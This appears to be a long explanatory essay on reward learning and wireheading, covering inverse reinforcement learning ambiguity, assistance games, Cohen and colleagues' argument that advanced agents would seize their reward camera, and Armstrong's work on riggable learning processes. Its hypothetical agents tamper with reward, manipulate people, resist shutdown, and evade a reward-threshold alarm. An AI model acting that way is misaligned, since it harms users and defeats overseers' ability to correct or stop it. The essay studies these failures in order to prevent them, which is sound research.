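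With a simulated human, AssistanceZero built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3 per cent and saved the human four actions. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. Participants also noticed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

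The Minecraft experiment is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, but it does not test corrupted observation. The assistant receives the exact state of the world and an exact record of the human's actions, and during training the simulator calculates the assistant's reward from the true plan. Laidlaw and colleagues say that assistance games remove incentives for deception because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward rather than on human feedback. That holds in Minecraft because the designers know the plan and can score the assistant against it.

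A general-purpose assistant would need some other source for the score. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models on written descriptions of tasks, with one model playing a user who knows the task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. They expect this to reduce the incentive to deceive, since an assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge. But the judge's verdict is also an observed reward, so training would favour deception again if the assistant could fool the judge.

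## Inferring goals when the data fit more than one

A machine that observes people perfectly may still be unable to tell what they want, because several goals can explain the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, but it matters for wireheading because the evidence also fits the goal of producing that evidence.

### Many reward functions for one policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes the function that assigns 0 to everything, because every policy is then equally good. A program that infers goals from chess games could therefore return the answer that the players don't care what happens, and no game would contradict it. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a margin.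 This excludes the zero function, but it is a convention for picking one answer and doesn't show that the answer is right.

Later methods usually assume noisy rationality, the exponential model of choice that Emmons and colleagues used for a human who makes mistakes. Someone who cared about nothing would then act at random, so purposeful play rules out the zero function. Other ambiguity remains. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function that would produce a known policy π. In simplified notation it is

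r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ · E[ν(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and ν can be any function of the state. The choice of ν makes no difference to behaviour because its contributions cancel along any path:

ν(s₀) − γν(s₁) + γν(s₁) − γ²ν(s₂) + … = ν(s₀).

Every plan that starts in s₀ gains the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that an expert's behaviour alone cannot determine the reward function any more closely than this. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general states and actions. It adds that behaviour does not constrain the reward at all in situations the expert has no chance of reaching.

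Suppose a woman presses a button in her hall that takes her to the garden, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. It could be that pressing the button is worth 0.9 to her and the garden nothing, or that the garden is worth 1 and pressing the button nothing. Either way, pressing has a total value of 0.9, so both explanations predict the same behaviour. But if an electrician rewires the button so that it leads to the cellar, a machine that has learned the first goal will keep pressing it, while a machine that has learned the second will stop. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the machine faces the same world as the woman did, but it becomes important when the machine can do things she could not, such as rewiring the button.

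Watching her after the rewiring would settle the question. More generally, the 2026 survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that a reward function learned in several environments will transfer to new ones if the environments' transition probabilities differ enough (formally, if the transition matrices are linearly independent), even if the reward's exact values remain unknown. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that in games, too, observing one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to determine a player's reward, or even a substitute that would lead the player to respond in nearly the same way.

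### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

These results all assume that the machine knows how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The machine can observe only the result,

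π = p(R).

To separate this problem from a mere shortage of data, they assume that the machine already knows π and the environment perfectly. Any reward function is then compatible with π, because there is always a planner that outputs π regardless of the reward. Three pairs are especially simple. One joins that indifferent planner to a reward of 0 for everything. The other two use the function

R_π(s, a) = 1 if the person takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise,

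or its negative. A greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, goes with R_π. The opposite planner, which always takes the action with the lowest, goes with −R_π.

A chess player wants to win but often leaves her queen undefended late in the evening. The table gives one sensible explanation of her play and three degenerate ones.

| Planner | Reward function | What a machine with this reward function would do |
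|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | R_π: 1 for whatever move she makes, 0 for any other | Copy her moves, including the blunders |
| Indifferent: makes the same moves whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything, since no move is better than another |
| Perversely irrational: always chooses the worst option | −R_π: −1 for whatever move she makes, 0 for any other | Avoid every move she would make |
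| Competent, but careless when tired | Positive for a win, negative for a loss | Play to win |

All four explanations predict every move correctly. The third is the most dangerous. The first is the least dangerous, since a machine that copies the player does no worse than she does, but that machine also can't help her stop blundering.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt rewards to show how badly learning from a biased person can go. Her behaviour is like a corrupted version of optimal behaviour, and if the corruption can take any form, no policy can guarantee a regret below half the maximum. They distinguish this problem from two ambiguities that Amin and Singh had described. The first is harmless, because adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number changes nothing. The second can be removed by observing people in enough different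 environments. This does not necessarily help with an irrational person, because the planner that always does the worst thing fits her behaviour in every environment.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

The usual response to a no-free-lunch theorem is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the explanation. Any compatible pair provides a way to compute π, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. This takes only a short extra program, of length c₁ at most, so

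K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁.

Each degenerate pair can in turn be computed from π with another short program, of length c₂ at most. It follows that

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂

for every compatible pair, including the right one. No explanation is therefore much simpler than the degenerate ones.

The right explanation is probably much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must also specify how much of each choice is preference and how much is error, and π does not contain that information. In one well-known experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would need to quantify that bias for every product and person. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and in another experiment some participants changed their minds about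 it after hearing an argument. If the sensible explanation of the chess player takes 100 more bits than a degenerate one, a simplicity prior makes it 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable, and observing more games cannot reduce the gap because both explanations predict them perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer that last part as a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments. The result also depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest description. Their result for the opposite reward function is firmer. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, because the two minus signs cancel. The minus signs add hardly any code, so a machine cannot use simplicity to determine whether the player is trying to win or lose.

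People nevertheless judge one another's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do so, people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and what counts as roughly rational. On this view, inverse reinforcement learning can work only if designers supply some of those assumptions, as practical methods already do when they assume noisy rationality. They also mention an early attempt to start from noisy rationality and let the planner adapt to a person's systematic mistakes.

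The choice of explanation also affects whether a machine can recognise that it is manipulating someone. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine manipulates people if it pushes them into situations where they act badly by the standard of their own reward function. A program that kept the player up late so that she would blunder would fit this definition. But under the fully rational and indifferent explanations, she never falls short of her reward function, so keeping her up would not count as manipulation.

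### Which errors about people are tolerable

Any assumption designers make about how people choose will be partly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study which errors leave the inferred reward function usable. They consider three standard assumptions: perfect optimality, noisy rationality, and a related model that balances reward against the randomness of behaviour. Assuming optimality leaves almost no room for error, while assuming noisy rationality leaves more. If the inferred reward function only has to identify the best policies, the noisy rationality assumption can be wrong in many ways, as long as people sometimes try every action and choose the best ones most often. If the reward function has to rank all policies correctly, the assumption can be wrong only about how noisy people are.

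Misjudging the noise level in a player's choices is harmless. Suppose she chooses the better of two moves 73 per cent of the time, and that move is worth 1 more than the other. A machine that assumes she is twice as sensitive to value as she is will infer a difference of 0.5. It will also halve every other difference, so the ranking of moves stays the same.

A wrong assumption about patience does more damage. Suppose a sandwich is worth 4 to someone, soup 6 and a hot meal 8, and each hour of waiting halves a meal's value to her. She is indifferent between a sandwich now and a hot meal in an hour. If the machine assumes an hourly discount factor of 0.9, it will infer that the hot meal is worth 4/0.9, or about 4.4, so when all three are ready at once, it will bring her soup although she would prefer the hot meal. Skalse and Abate find that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount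 factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to.

Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), allows for small errors in the inferred reward and examines how large they can become. It concludes that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the reward function. For example, someone who chooses tea over coffee 50.1 per cent of the time and someone who does so 49.9 per cent of the time behave almost identically, but their preferences are opposite. Mistaking one preference for the other does little harm if near-even choices mean that the person hardly cares, but it could do a lot of harm if she chose almost at random because she was confused about something important.

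### The box and the camera

The competing explanations so far have been about what a person wants. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) describe the same kind of ambiguity in the channel through which an agent learns its goal. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. This assumes away the difficulty of measuring what people want. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

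Suppose a camera reads a number displayed on a box to determine an agent's reward. Two hypotheses about what determines the reward fit everything the agent has seen. The distal hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it is the number the camera records. As long as nothing blocks the camera's view, both predict the same rewards, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value, as in Everitt and Hutter's account of direct wireheading. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a similar case, where people reward a machine for putting an apricot on a plate and a sufficiently capable machine finds other ways to produce the same input.

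Cohen and colleagues go further and argue that the agent will test the two hypotheses and then seize control of the camera. The argument requires six assumptions. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimated how likely each is to fail among very advanced agents whose makers do not try to avoid it.

| Assumption | Where it might fail | Cohen's estimate that it fails |
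|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person | Narrow tasks where it need not learn what earns reward | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the costs and benefits of learning | Pessimistic agents and quantilisers | 40% that it fails for at least 40% |
| 3. It has no large initial bias against the camera hypothesis | Agents that know only a toy world, such as a chessboard | 25% that it fails for at least 35% |
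| 4. It can test the difference cheaply | Agents that care only about the near future | 30% that it fails for at least 30% |
| 5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | Agents in sealed surroundings | 15% that it fails for at least 10% |
| 6. It can beat a less capable agent in any game that it is possible to win | A world where no agent becomes that capable | 5% that it fails for at least 1% |

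Cohen deliberately chose optimistic figures, so they overstate his own belief that the assumptions will fail. They are personal judgements, not measurements.

The first four assumptions lead to the experiment. Between the box and the camera, the agent holds a piece of paper showing a different number from the box, and it receives the paper's number as its reward. The box hypothesis predicted the box's number, so the agent rejects it. From then on, the agent tries to maximise the number the camera records.

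Given the last two assumptions, this leads to disaster. Holding up a paper with a 1 on it gives full reward for the moment, but people would object and switch the agent off. Even after the agent had secured itself against people, it could always make the camera a little safer. A short version of the argument in The Conversation adds asteroids and cosmic rays to the threats it would guard against. The agent would have a use for every available unit of energy, but people need energy to grow food. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would win that competition.

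In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, a host asked why the agent would not simply edit its own code, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that an agent that only set its reward to the maximum would expect people to shut it down the next day, so it would have to take over the world as well.

### When is the test worth making?

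The second, third and fourth assumptions depend on one another, and a rough calculation shows how. Suppose the agent will act for N steps. A plan designed for the true hypothesis earns 1 per step, and a plan designed for the false one earns 0.5. The agent assigns a probability p of less than one half to the camera hypothesis. Without a test it does best to serve the box, which has an expected value of N(1 − p/2). If a test costs c, testing first is worth N − c. The agent therefore tests if

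p > 2c / N.

If an agent acts for ten steps and must give up 1 unit of reward to run a test, the test is worthwhile only if p is more than 0.2. If the agent acts for a billion steps, a p of just over two in a billion is enough. Cohen therefore regards making agents short-sighted as a straightforward solution. For the same reason, he doubts that anyone can prevent every test that requires giving up little reward, since a brilliant agent has to find only one.

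The strongest objection is that an agent's prior may favour the intended goal because it is simpler. Cohen accepts that an agent which has seen nothing but chess would strongly favour the hypothesis that reward comes from winning. The alternative takes far longer to describe because it requires a planet, a computer that simulates chess games, and a memory cell that records who won. He argues that the simpler hypothesis loses this advantage for agents that do useful work in the real world. They need to understand computers and cameras anyway, so including a camera in the explanation of reward adds little to its length. He also expects many future agents to start from a pretrained model of the world.

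That argument makes a small bias plausible but does not show how small it would be. If the prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit of description, a difference of 29 bits is enough to stop the billion-step agent from testing. If the agent gives up only a thousandth as much to run the test, stopping it takes about ten more bits. Nobody knows how to measure this difference in a trained system, so the assumption could fail for some agents and hold for others that look much the same.

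Some critics deny that trained networks seek reward. Cohen replies that an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to use the score to learn what counts as success. It can then interfere with the score, whether or not "reward" is the right word for its goal.

### What the test can and cannot refute

The experiment refutes the box hypothesis only if that hypothesis equates the observed reward with the number on the box. A value learner can distinguish the observed reward from the true one, so it can continue to believe that the true reward is the number on the box and conclude that the paper gave it a false reading. A second value learner might believe that the true reward is the number reaching the camera, and would consider the reading correct. Both expected to see the number on the paper, so the result gives neither of them evidence about which belief is right.

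This fits the more general claim in the abstract of the 2022 paper that an agent learning its goal from observations can never separate the message from what the message is about. If people send a large reward because they are satisfied with the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. The experiment therefore no longer pushes a value learner towards the camera, but the data still fit both goals equally well, so the learner's behaviour depends on its prior.

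In his essay, Cohen discusses a related case in which an agent no longer sees any rewards and knows it. The agent can't test the two hypotheses, so it maximises a weighted average of reward under each. A very capable agent might nearly satisfy both by putting a 1 in front of the camera and using vast resources both to protect it and to improve the world. Such an agent tampers without ever running a test. People may still do well, because the agent still gives some weight to the number on the box, but this depends on how much the two projects compete for the same resources.

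### Assistance games

Cohen and colleagues also apply their argument to assistance games. Cohen explains in his essay that whether an agent learns from rewards or from a person's actions, it has to consider hypotheses in which its goal is to control the physical process that delivers the evidence. A person's actions reach the agent through a camera or a keyboard, so its goal may be whatever her actual actions indicate or whatever the recorded ones do. Under the second hypothesis, the agent gains by making the record show her asking for something easy.

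The game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined seems to exclude this. The parameter θ, which determines what the human wants, is drawn at random before anyone acts, so nothing the machine later does to the record can change it. A machine that applied this rule literally would give the second hypothesis a probability of zero, and forging the record would only mislead it. In effect, the game's definition violates the third assumption because it builds in an unlimited bias towards the human's real wishes.

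The protection depends on how accurately the machine models the way a person's wishes lead to recorded actions. The rules of a theoretical game supply that model, but a machine in the real world has to learn most of it. If it must also learn which physical events count as the person's actions, Cohen's argument applies again. Designers could specify those events by hand, but Carey's example of a programming error shows the danger of giving zero probability to a mistake. The argument therefore shows that assuming a fixed θ cannot protect a machine that has to work out for itself what θ refers to, though it does not show that every assistance game leads to wireheading.

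### Evidence and assumptions that could break the tie

One source of evidence about people's goals is whether they tamper when they could. Suppose a noisily rational worker could easily hold a card in front of the camera, and this would be worth 3 to her if she cared about the camera's number and nothing if she cared about the world. She would leave the card alone with probability 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.047, if she cared about the number, and half the time if she cared about the world. Each time she leaves it alone, the odds that she cares about the world rather than the number rise by a factor of about 10.5. Over ten such occasions, they rise by a factor of about 17 billion.

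This inference works only if the demonstrations include situations where tampering is possible, since behaviour provides no evidence about situations that people never reach. It also relies on a model of how the worker acts on her goals. If she always did the opposite of what served them, her choice not to tamper would show that she cared about the camera. And the inference distinguishes only between two theories of what she wants. It cannot rule out the hypothesis that the recorded actions themselves define the machine's goal, because every recorded action is consistent with it.

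Designers could also label examples of tampering as wrong. In the interview, the other host suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards do not count. Cohen pointed out that the agent has to receive this message somehow, perhaps when an operator presses a button. The camera hypothesis can then become "the number that the camera sees while nobody presses the button", which still fits all the data but is slightly more complicated. Cohen thinks it may be possible to repeat such steps until the agent is biased enough against the camera hypothesis, and he would like researchers to test this.

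Decoupled feedback could supply judgements about tampering from a place where nobody has tampered, but Cohen doubts that people could judge the cases that matter most. An agent might take a long series of complicated actions that secretly start another program, which works on the agent's behalf while the agent's observations still look normal. A person who saw only those actions and observations could not be expected to give them a low score. The agent would then learn to value whatever looks good to an evaluator with limited information. This objection is weaker for simple tampering, such as putting a piece of paper in front of a camera, which an evaluator can easily recognise.

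Operators may also be able to detect an agent's intention to tamper without settling what it believes about its goal. Cohen suggests never giving the agent a reward above 0.9 and then checking whether its model predicts a reward of 1 for the plan it intends to follow. If so, the agent probably expects to take control of the reward, and operators can shut it down. But they should not train the agent to avoid triggering this alarm, because it could then tamper and keep the reward just below the threshold.

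Cohen also considers designs that limit how much the agent can learn about its goal, which removes its reason to test. In one, by Shah and colleagues, the agent assumes that people had already arranged the world to suit their goals before it was switched on, and infers those goals from the state of the world at that moment. In inverse reward design, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent assumes that the designers chose its training rewards from a limited set of options, as the best way to teach it a different reward function that it never sees. The original version also makes the agent cautious. The agent scores each plan under several plausible reward functions and chooses the plan whose lowest score is highest.

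This kind of caution does not by itself remove the incentive to tamper. If the camera hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the plan with the best worst-case score must score well under it too, so the agent still has an incentive to control the camera. Cohen thinks these designs are potentially promising, but they limit the agent's ability to improve its understanding of its goal. Inverse reward design also requires someone to specify which reward functions the designers could have chosen, and Cohen reports that he has tried and failed to find a satisfactory way to do this, even in theory.

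## Learning a reward function while acting

An agent that finishes learning what people want before it acts cannot influence what it learns. Designers often want it to keep learning while it acts, however, because people may notice a badly specified goal only when they see the agent exploit it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that learns its reward function and maximises it at the same time. Such an agent can influence which reward function it learns, and it gains by learning one that is easy to satisfy.

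Armstrong had earlier called this a form of wireheading that value learners are particularly vulnerable to. His example in *Rigging is a form of wireheading* is a bot that guards the private part of a web forum and earns reward for admitting users who know the password. At first the bot can only ask users for the password, and their answers show who has a right to enter. If its designers then let it send any message, its best policy is to tell every user the password and admit them all. One reader objected that knowing a password had always been a poor measure of authorisation. That is true, but the measure was informative until the bot could tell users the password.

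### From histories to beliefs about reward

Armstrong and colleagues describe the agent's entire run as a history h, a sequence of actions and observations of fixed length. A reward function R assigns a number to each complete history. A learning process is a rule that turns a complete history into a probability for each reward function,

P(R | h).

The rule can be Bayesian updating, but it can also be "adopt whatever the human says last" or "ignore everything". A policy π is then worth

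V(π) = Σ P(h | π) · [ Σ P(R | h) · R(h) ],

where the outer sum runs over histories and the inner one over reward functions. As in Dewey's formula, the agent judges each future by the beliefs it would hold there.

In the paper's running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the answer determines the child's reward function. The banker reward function is easy to satisfy and yields a reward of 10, while the doctor reward function yields 1. The child always follows the same rule, but whether it can manipulate the outcome depends on what it already knows about its parents.

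| What the child knows beforehand | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree with each other, but the child does not know on which career | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other | Can change the answer, but not its probability | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Decides the career | Riggable |

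### Why a fixed fact is safe

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's expected final belief does not depend on its policy. For every reward function R, the sum

Σ P(h | π) · P(R | h)

has to be the same for all policies π, and the same must hold from every later point in the run. (Strictly, Armstrong and colleagues apply the condition to the average reward function, which is what determines behaviour.) This extends conservation of expected ethics to sequences of actions. A process that fails the condition is riggable.

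Being uninfluenceable is a stronger requirement. Let μ stand for the environment, including hidden facts such as each parent's opinion. A fixed rule P(R | μ) must determine which reward function is right in each environment, and the agent's belief must be

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

In other words, the agent is uncertain about the reward only because it is uncertain about the environment. Every process of this kind is also unriggable. By Bayes' rule, the agent's expected belief about the environment equals its present belief, whatever it plans to do:

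Σ P(h | π) · P(μ | h) = P(μ).

The agent's expected belief in R is therefore Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ), which does not depend on its policy π. The agent can decide whether to look for evidence about R, but looking does not change R, just as opening the fridge does not change whether there is milk in it.

"Whatever the human says at the end" offers no such protection. The human has not yet given the final answer, so the agent can influence it through what it says and does. If the child can get its parents to say "banker", the reward rises from 1 to 10.

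### A certain loss

Rigging can lead an agent to choose an option that is worse under every reward function it is considering. Suppose an agent assigns equal probability to reward functions A and B. It can act honestly, which leaves those probabilities unchanged, or rig the learning process so that it becomes certain of B.

| Course | Reward under A | Reward under B | Final belief in B | Value the agent calculates |
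|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 10 | 1/2 | ½ · 6 + ½ · 10 = 8 |
| Rigged | 5 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

The agent takes the rigged course and loses 1 whichever reward function is right. Its mistake is to judge the two courses by different standards. If its belief in B had the same value q on both, the honest course would be worth 6 + 4q and the rigged one 5 + 4q, so the honest course would always be worth 1 more. But B assigns 4 more than A to either course, so raising q from one half to 1 adds 2 to the calculated value. The agent will therefore give up any amount of reward less than 2 to raise q in this way.

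Armstrong and colleagues produce the same effect by subtracting 1 from the child's reward if it asks its mother, who will say banker, instead of its father, who will say doctor. The child still asks its mother, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 by asking her and only 1 by asking its father. An earlier post by Armstrong, *Reward function learning the learning process*, describes a robot that can set its own goal to cooking or washing by pushing a lever. Its best policy is to cook two pizzas, walk to the lever, and set its goal to cooking. The walk earns no reward and serves only to justify the cooking it has already done. Cooking and then stopping would be better under both goals.

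An unriggable learning process rules out such losses. Suppose one course of action is better than another under every reward function. For each function, there is a number below everything the better course yields and above everything the worse one yields. The agent's expected belief about the reward function is the same on both courses, so the average of these numbers, weighted by that belief, is also the same. The better course scores above this average and the worse one below it, so the agent never chooses the worse one.

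The converse is more limited, because a riggable process does not always cause a loss. Rigging might sacrifice no reward, or it might sacrifice more than the agent would gain, in which case the agent has no reason to do it. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any riggable process, one can substitute other reward functions, while keeping the structure of the learning rule, so that the best policy accepts a guaranteed loss. Their proof finds a point where two actions lead to different conclusions on average, R₁ and R₂. It then sets the rewards so that the first action yields 1 under R₁ and −1 under R₂, while the second yields 2 under R₁ and 0 under R₂. The agent takes the first action, even though the second yields 1 more under both functions, because the first leads it to R₁ and a value of 1, while the second would lead it to R₂ and a value of 0. A particular system may never face such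 rewards, but designers who don't yet know the reward function would find it hard to rule them out.

### Unriggable processes that an agent can still exploit

An agent that can't shift its average belief about the reward function can still manipulate the learning process. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program's reward function rewards it if that colour wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two reward functions but not the colours. Whether or not it does, each reward function has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The program makes the swap because it can then get full reward by losing on purpose. This resembles the sensor that swaps 1 and −1, except that here the program gains from the swap.

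*Uninfluenceable agents*, another of Armstrong's posts, describes an agent that can either wait for a person to confirm its goal or choose the goal itself at random. Choosing at random, like rewiring people at random, can leave the average belief unchanged, and the agent may prefer it to waiting. *Reward function learning* describes a robot that can ask an adult what to do or ask an infant, who answers at random. If the robot must obey whoever answers first, and the infant is nearer, it asks the infant.

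This kind of unriggability is also fragile. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives an example in which the child finds a parent's diary before asking. Each parent was equally likely to say either career, but the diary shows that the mother will say banker. Asking her is now certain to lead to banking, while asking the father still leads to it half the time, so the process has become riggable. If the parents had agreed on a career in advance, the diary would have changed the child's expectations about both of them equally. Armstrong concludes that a process that remains unriggable whatever the agent finds out must be uninfluenceable.

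In a related theorem, Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly with a different set of environments, that gives every history the same probability and the same average reward function. Armstrong's post illustrates this with a ghost that has already decided on the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child hears "banker" and "doctor" with the same probabilities as before, but a single cause that the child cannot affect now determines both parents' answers.

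The theorem offers limited reassurance because the two processes lead to the same behaviour, so an agent that exploited the first behaves identically under the second. The equivalent process may also involve reward functions that nobody intended. For the child with two independent parents, one construction makes the right reward function 3/2 times the banker function minus 1/2 times the doctor function when both parents favour banking. This gives the correct averages, but it penalises success as a doctor, which neither parent asked for.

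### Compensating the agent for a change of goal

In 2015, Armstrong proposed a way to let people change an agent's goal without giving it a reason to resist or encourage the change. When a signal replaces the agent's utility function u with v, the agent also receives a constant adjustment:

new utility = v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change fails).

Suppose the agent expects 10 from continuing with u and 4 from pursuing v. After the change its utility is v − 4 + 10, which it expects to be worth 10. It therefore has nothing to gain by blocking the signal, or by sending it when v is the easier goal. The agent pursues u as well as it can before the change and v afterwards. (For the second expectation to have a meaning, a random event must have a tiny chance of blocking the signal for good.)

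Indifference has its own drawbacks. The agent will sacrifice anything it will value later for a slight gain in what it values now. It may also neglect the equipment that delivers the signal, or build other agents that cannot change their goals. Armstrong notes that one could add a positive desire to learn, but this would upset the balance that makes the agent indifferent.

### Learning what the person would have said

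Another remedy is to change what the agent is trying to find out. Suppose designers tell it to maximise the reward function that someone wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The agent cannot alter the past, so it can only discover what was written. If the designers instead tell it to maximise the reward function that the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. Armstrong and colleagues suggest telling the agent to maximise the reward function that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still write its own note, but it would learn nothing by doing so about what the person would have written.

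In general, the designers choose a default policy π₀ and ask what the original learning process would have concluded in each environment if the agent had followed it:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h).

This quantity depends on the environment and the default policy, but not on what the agent actually does, so the construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable. In the example of the certain loss, if the default policy is the honest course, the agent assigns a probability of one half to each reward function whatever it does. The honest course is still worth 8, but the value of the rigged one falls to ½ · 5 + ½ · 9 = 7.

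Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in a 4 × 3 grid. Money is one square north of the start and a stethoscope is one square south. The father is one square west of the start and the mother is two squares east. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, reaching the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor function, and every move gives −0.1 under both. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function, and until then the agent assigns each function a probability of one half.

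The experimenters trained two agents 1,000 times in each setting. The standard agent used this learning process unchanged. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer defined its correct reward. The experimenters scored both agents by that definition.

| What the agents know about the parents | What the standard agent does | Value it calculates | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
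|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but may say either | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setting, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but its rule doesn't count her answer until the agent hears it, so the agent makes a pointless trip that lowers its reward by 0.4 under both reward functions. In the second setting, it knows that both parents would say doctor, and it avoids asking so that it can keep giving the banker function half the weight. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer, and it gets the wrong answer half the time.

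The third result depends on the experimenters' decision that the mother is right. The first two hold either way, since the trip is wasteful under either reward function and the parents agree in the second setting. The grid is small enough to work out the best policies by hand, and the agents knew exactly how likely each answer was. The experiment illustrates the theory well, but it cannot show how often a trained system would behave like this in practice.

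### What the counterfactual needs

The counterfactual agent's behaviour depends on the default policy. If the default in the grid had been to stand still, the agent would have asked nobody, and its belief would have remained at one half in every environment. The counterfactual agent would then take the money even when both parents would say doctor. Its learning process would still be uninfluenceable, because a belief that never changes cannot be manipulated. Uninfluenceability removes the incentive to manipulate, but it does not make the goal a good one. *Reward function learning* points out that a rule to find out what the adult wants and do the opposite is also uninfluenceable.

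The agent also needs a correct causal model of the person. It never sees the world in which nobody switched it on, so it has to infer what she would have written there from other evidence, such as her old letters. It treats what she says now only as evidence about that world. Suppose the agent wrongly concludes that she would have asked it to clear out the attic. If she begs it to stop, and it attributes her distress to its own presence in the house, it will carry on. Defining the goal by this counterfactual prevents the agent from changing its goal by influencing her, but it can also prevent her from correcting the agent's mistake.

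The phrase "would have said" also needs a clear meaning. One way to define it is to install a random device with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the agent from starting, and to ask what the person would write if it did. In a comment on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, warned that conditioning on extremely unlikely events can lead to strange beliefs. For example, suppose there is a one-in-100,000 chance that a saboteur has fixed the device so that it always stops the agent. If the device does stop the agent, sabotage is about ten times as likely as chance to be the cause. The agent would therefore mostly be learning what the person would say in a world with saboteurs. Giving the device a higher chance of stopping the agent would reduce this problem, but the agent would fail to start more often.

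Some values may not yet exist for the agent to learn. A commenter on *Uninfluenceable agents* raised this worry on behalf of pessimists about value learning, who hold that people construct their ultimate values through reflection over time. If so, an agent that treats those values as already settled when it starts would learn the wrong ones. Another commenter replied that the values are already implicit in how a person's brain works, since otherwise she would have no reason to care where her reflection led. The first commenter distinguished narrow values, such as having a nice time now, from ambitious ones about how the universe should be in the long run. Armstrong thought narrow values would be the same in many counterfactual situations, while ambitious ones would depend heavily on the details. The method therefore seems better suited to an assistant with everyday tasks than to a machine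 that has to decide humanity's future.

Even a perfect counterfactual can discard useful information. Suppose a woman would have asked for more of her usual medicine, and the agent discovers that it is damaging her kidneys. She would change her mind if the agent told her, but in the world without the agent she never finds out. The agent can still act on the discovery if the process learns that she wants to be healthy, but if it learns only what she would have requested, the agent gets her the medicine. A default policy of reporting any discovery and then asking would help, although the designers would have to choose the wording in advance, and the wording could affect her answer.

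Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make one uninfluenceable, designers must settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and correct. The calculation of the certain loss indicates how much reward an agent might sacrifice under such a compromise. If one reward function yields 4 more than the other and the agent can shift its belief by at most 0.05, it will sacrifice no more than 0.2 to do so. This limit grows with the difference in reward, so a small shift in belief could still matter if one goal were vastly easier than another.

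### A fixed fact that includes the manipulation

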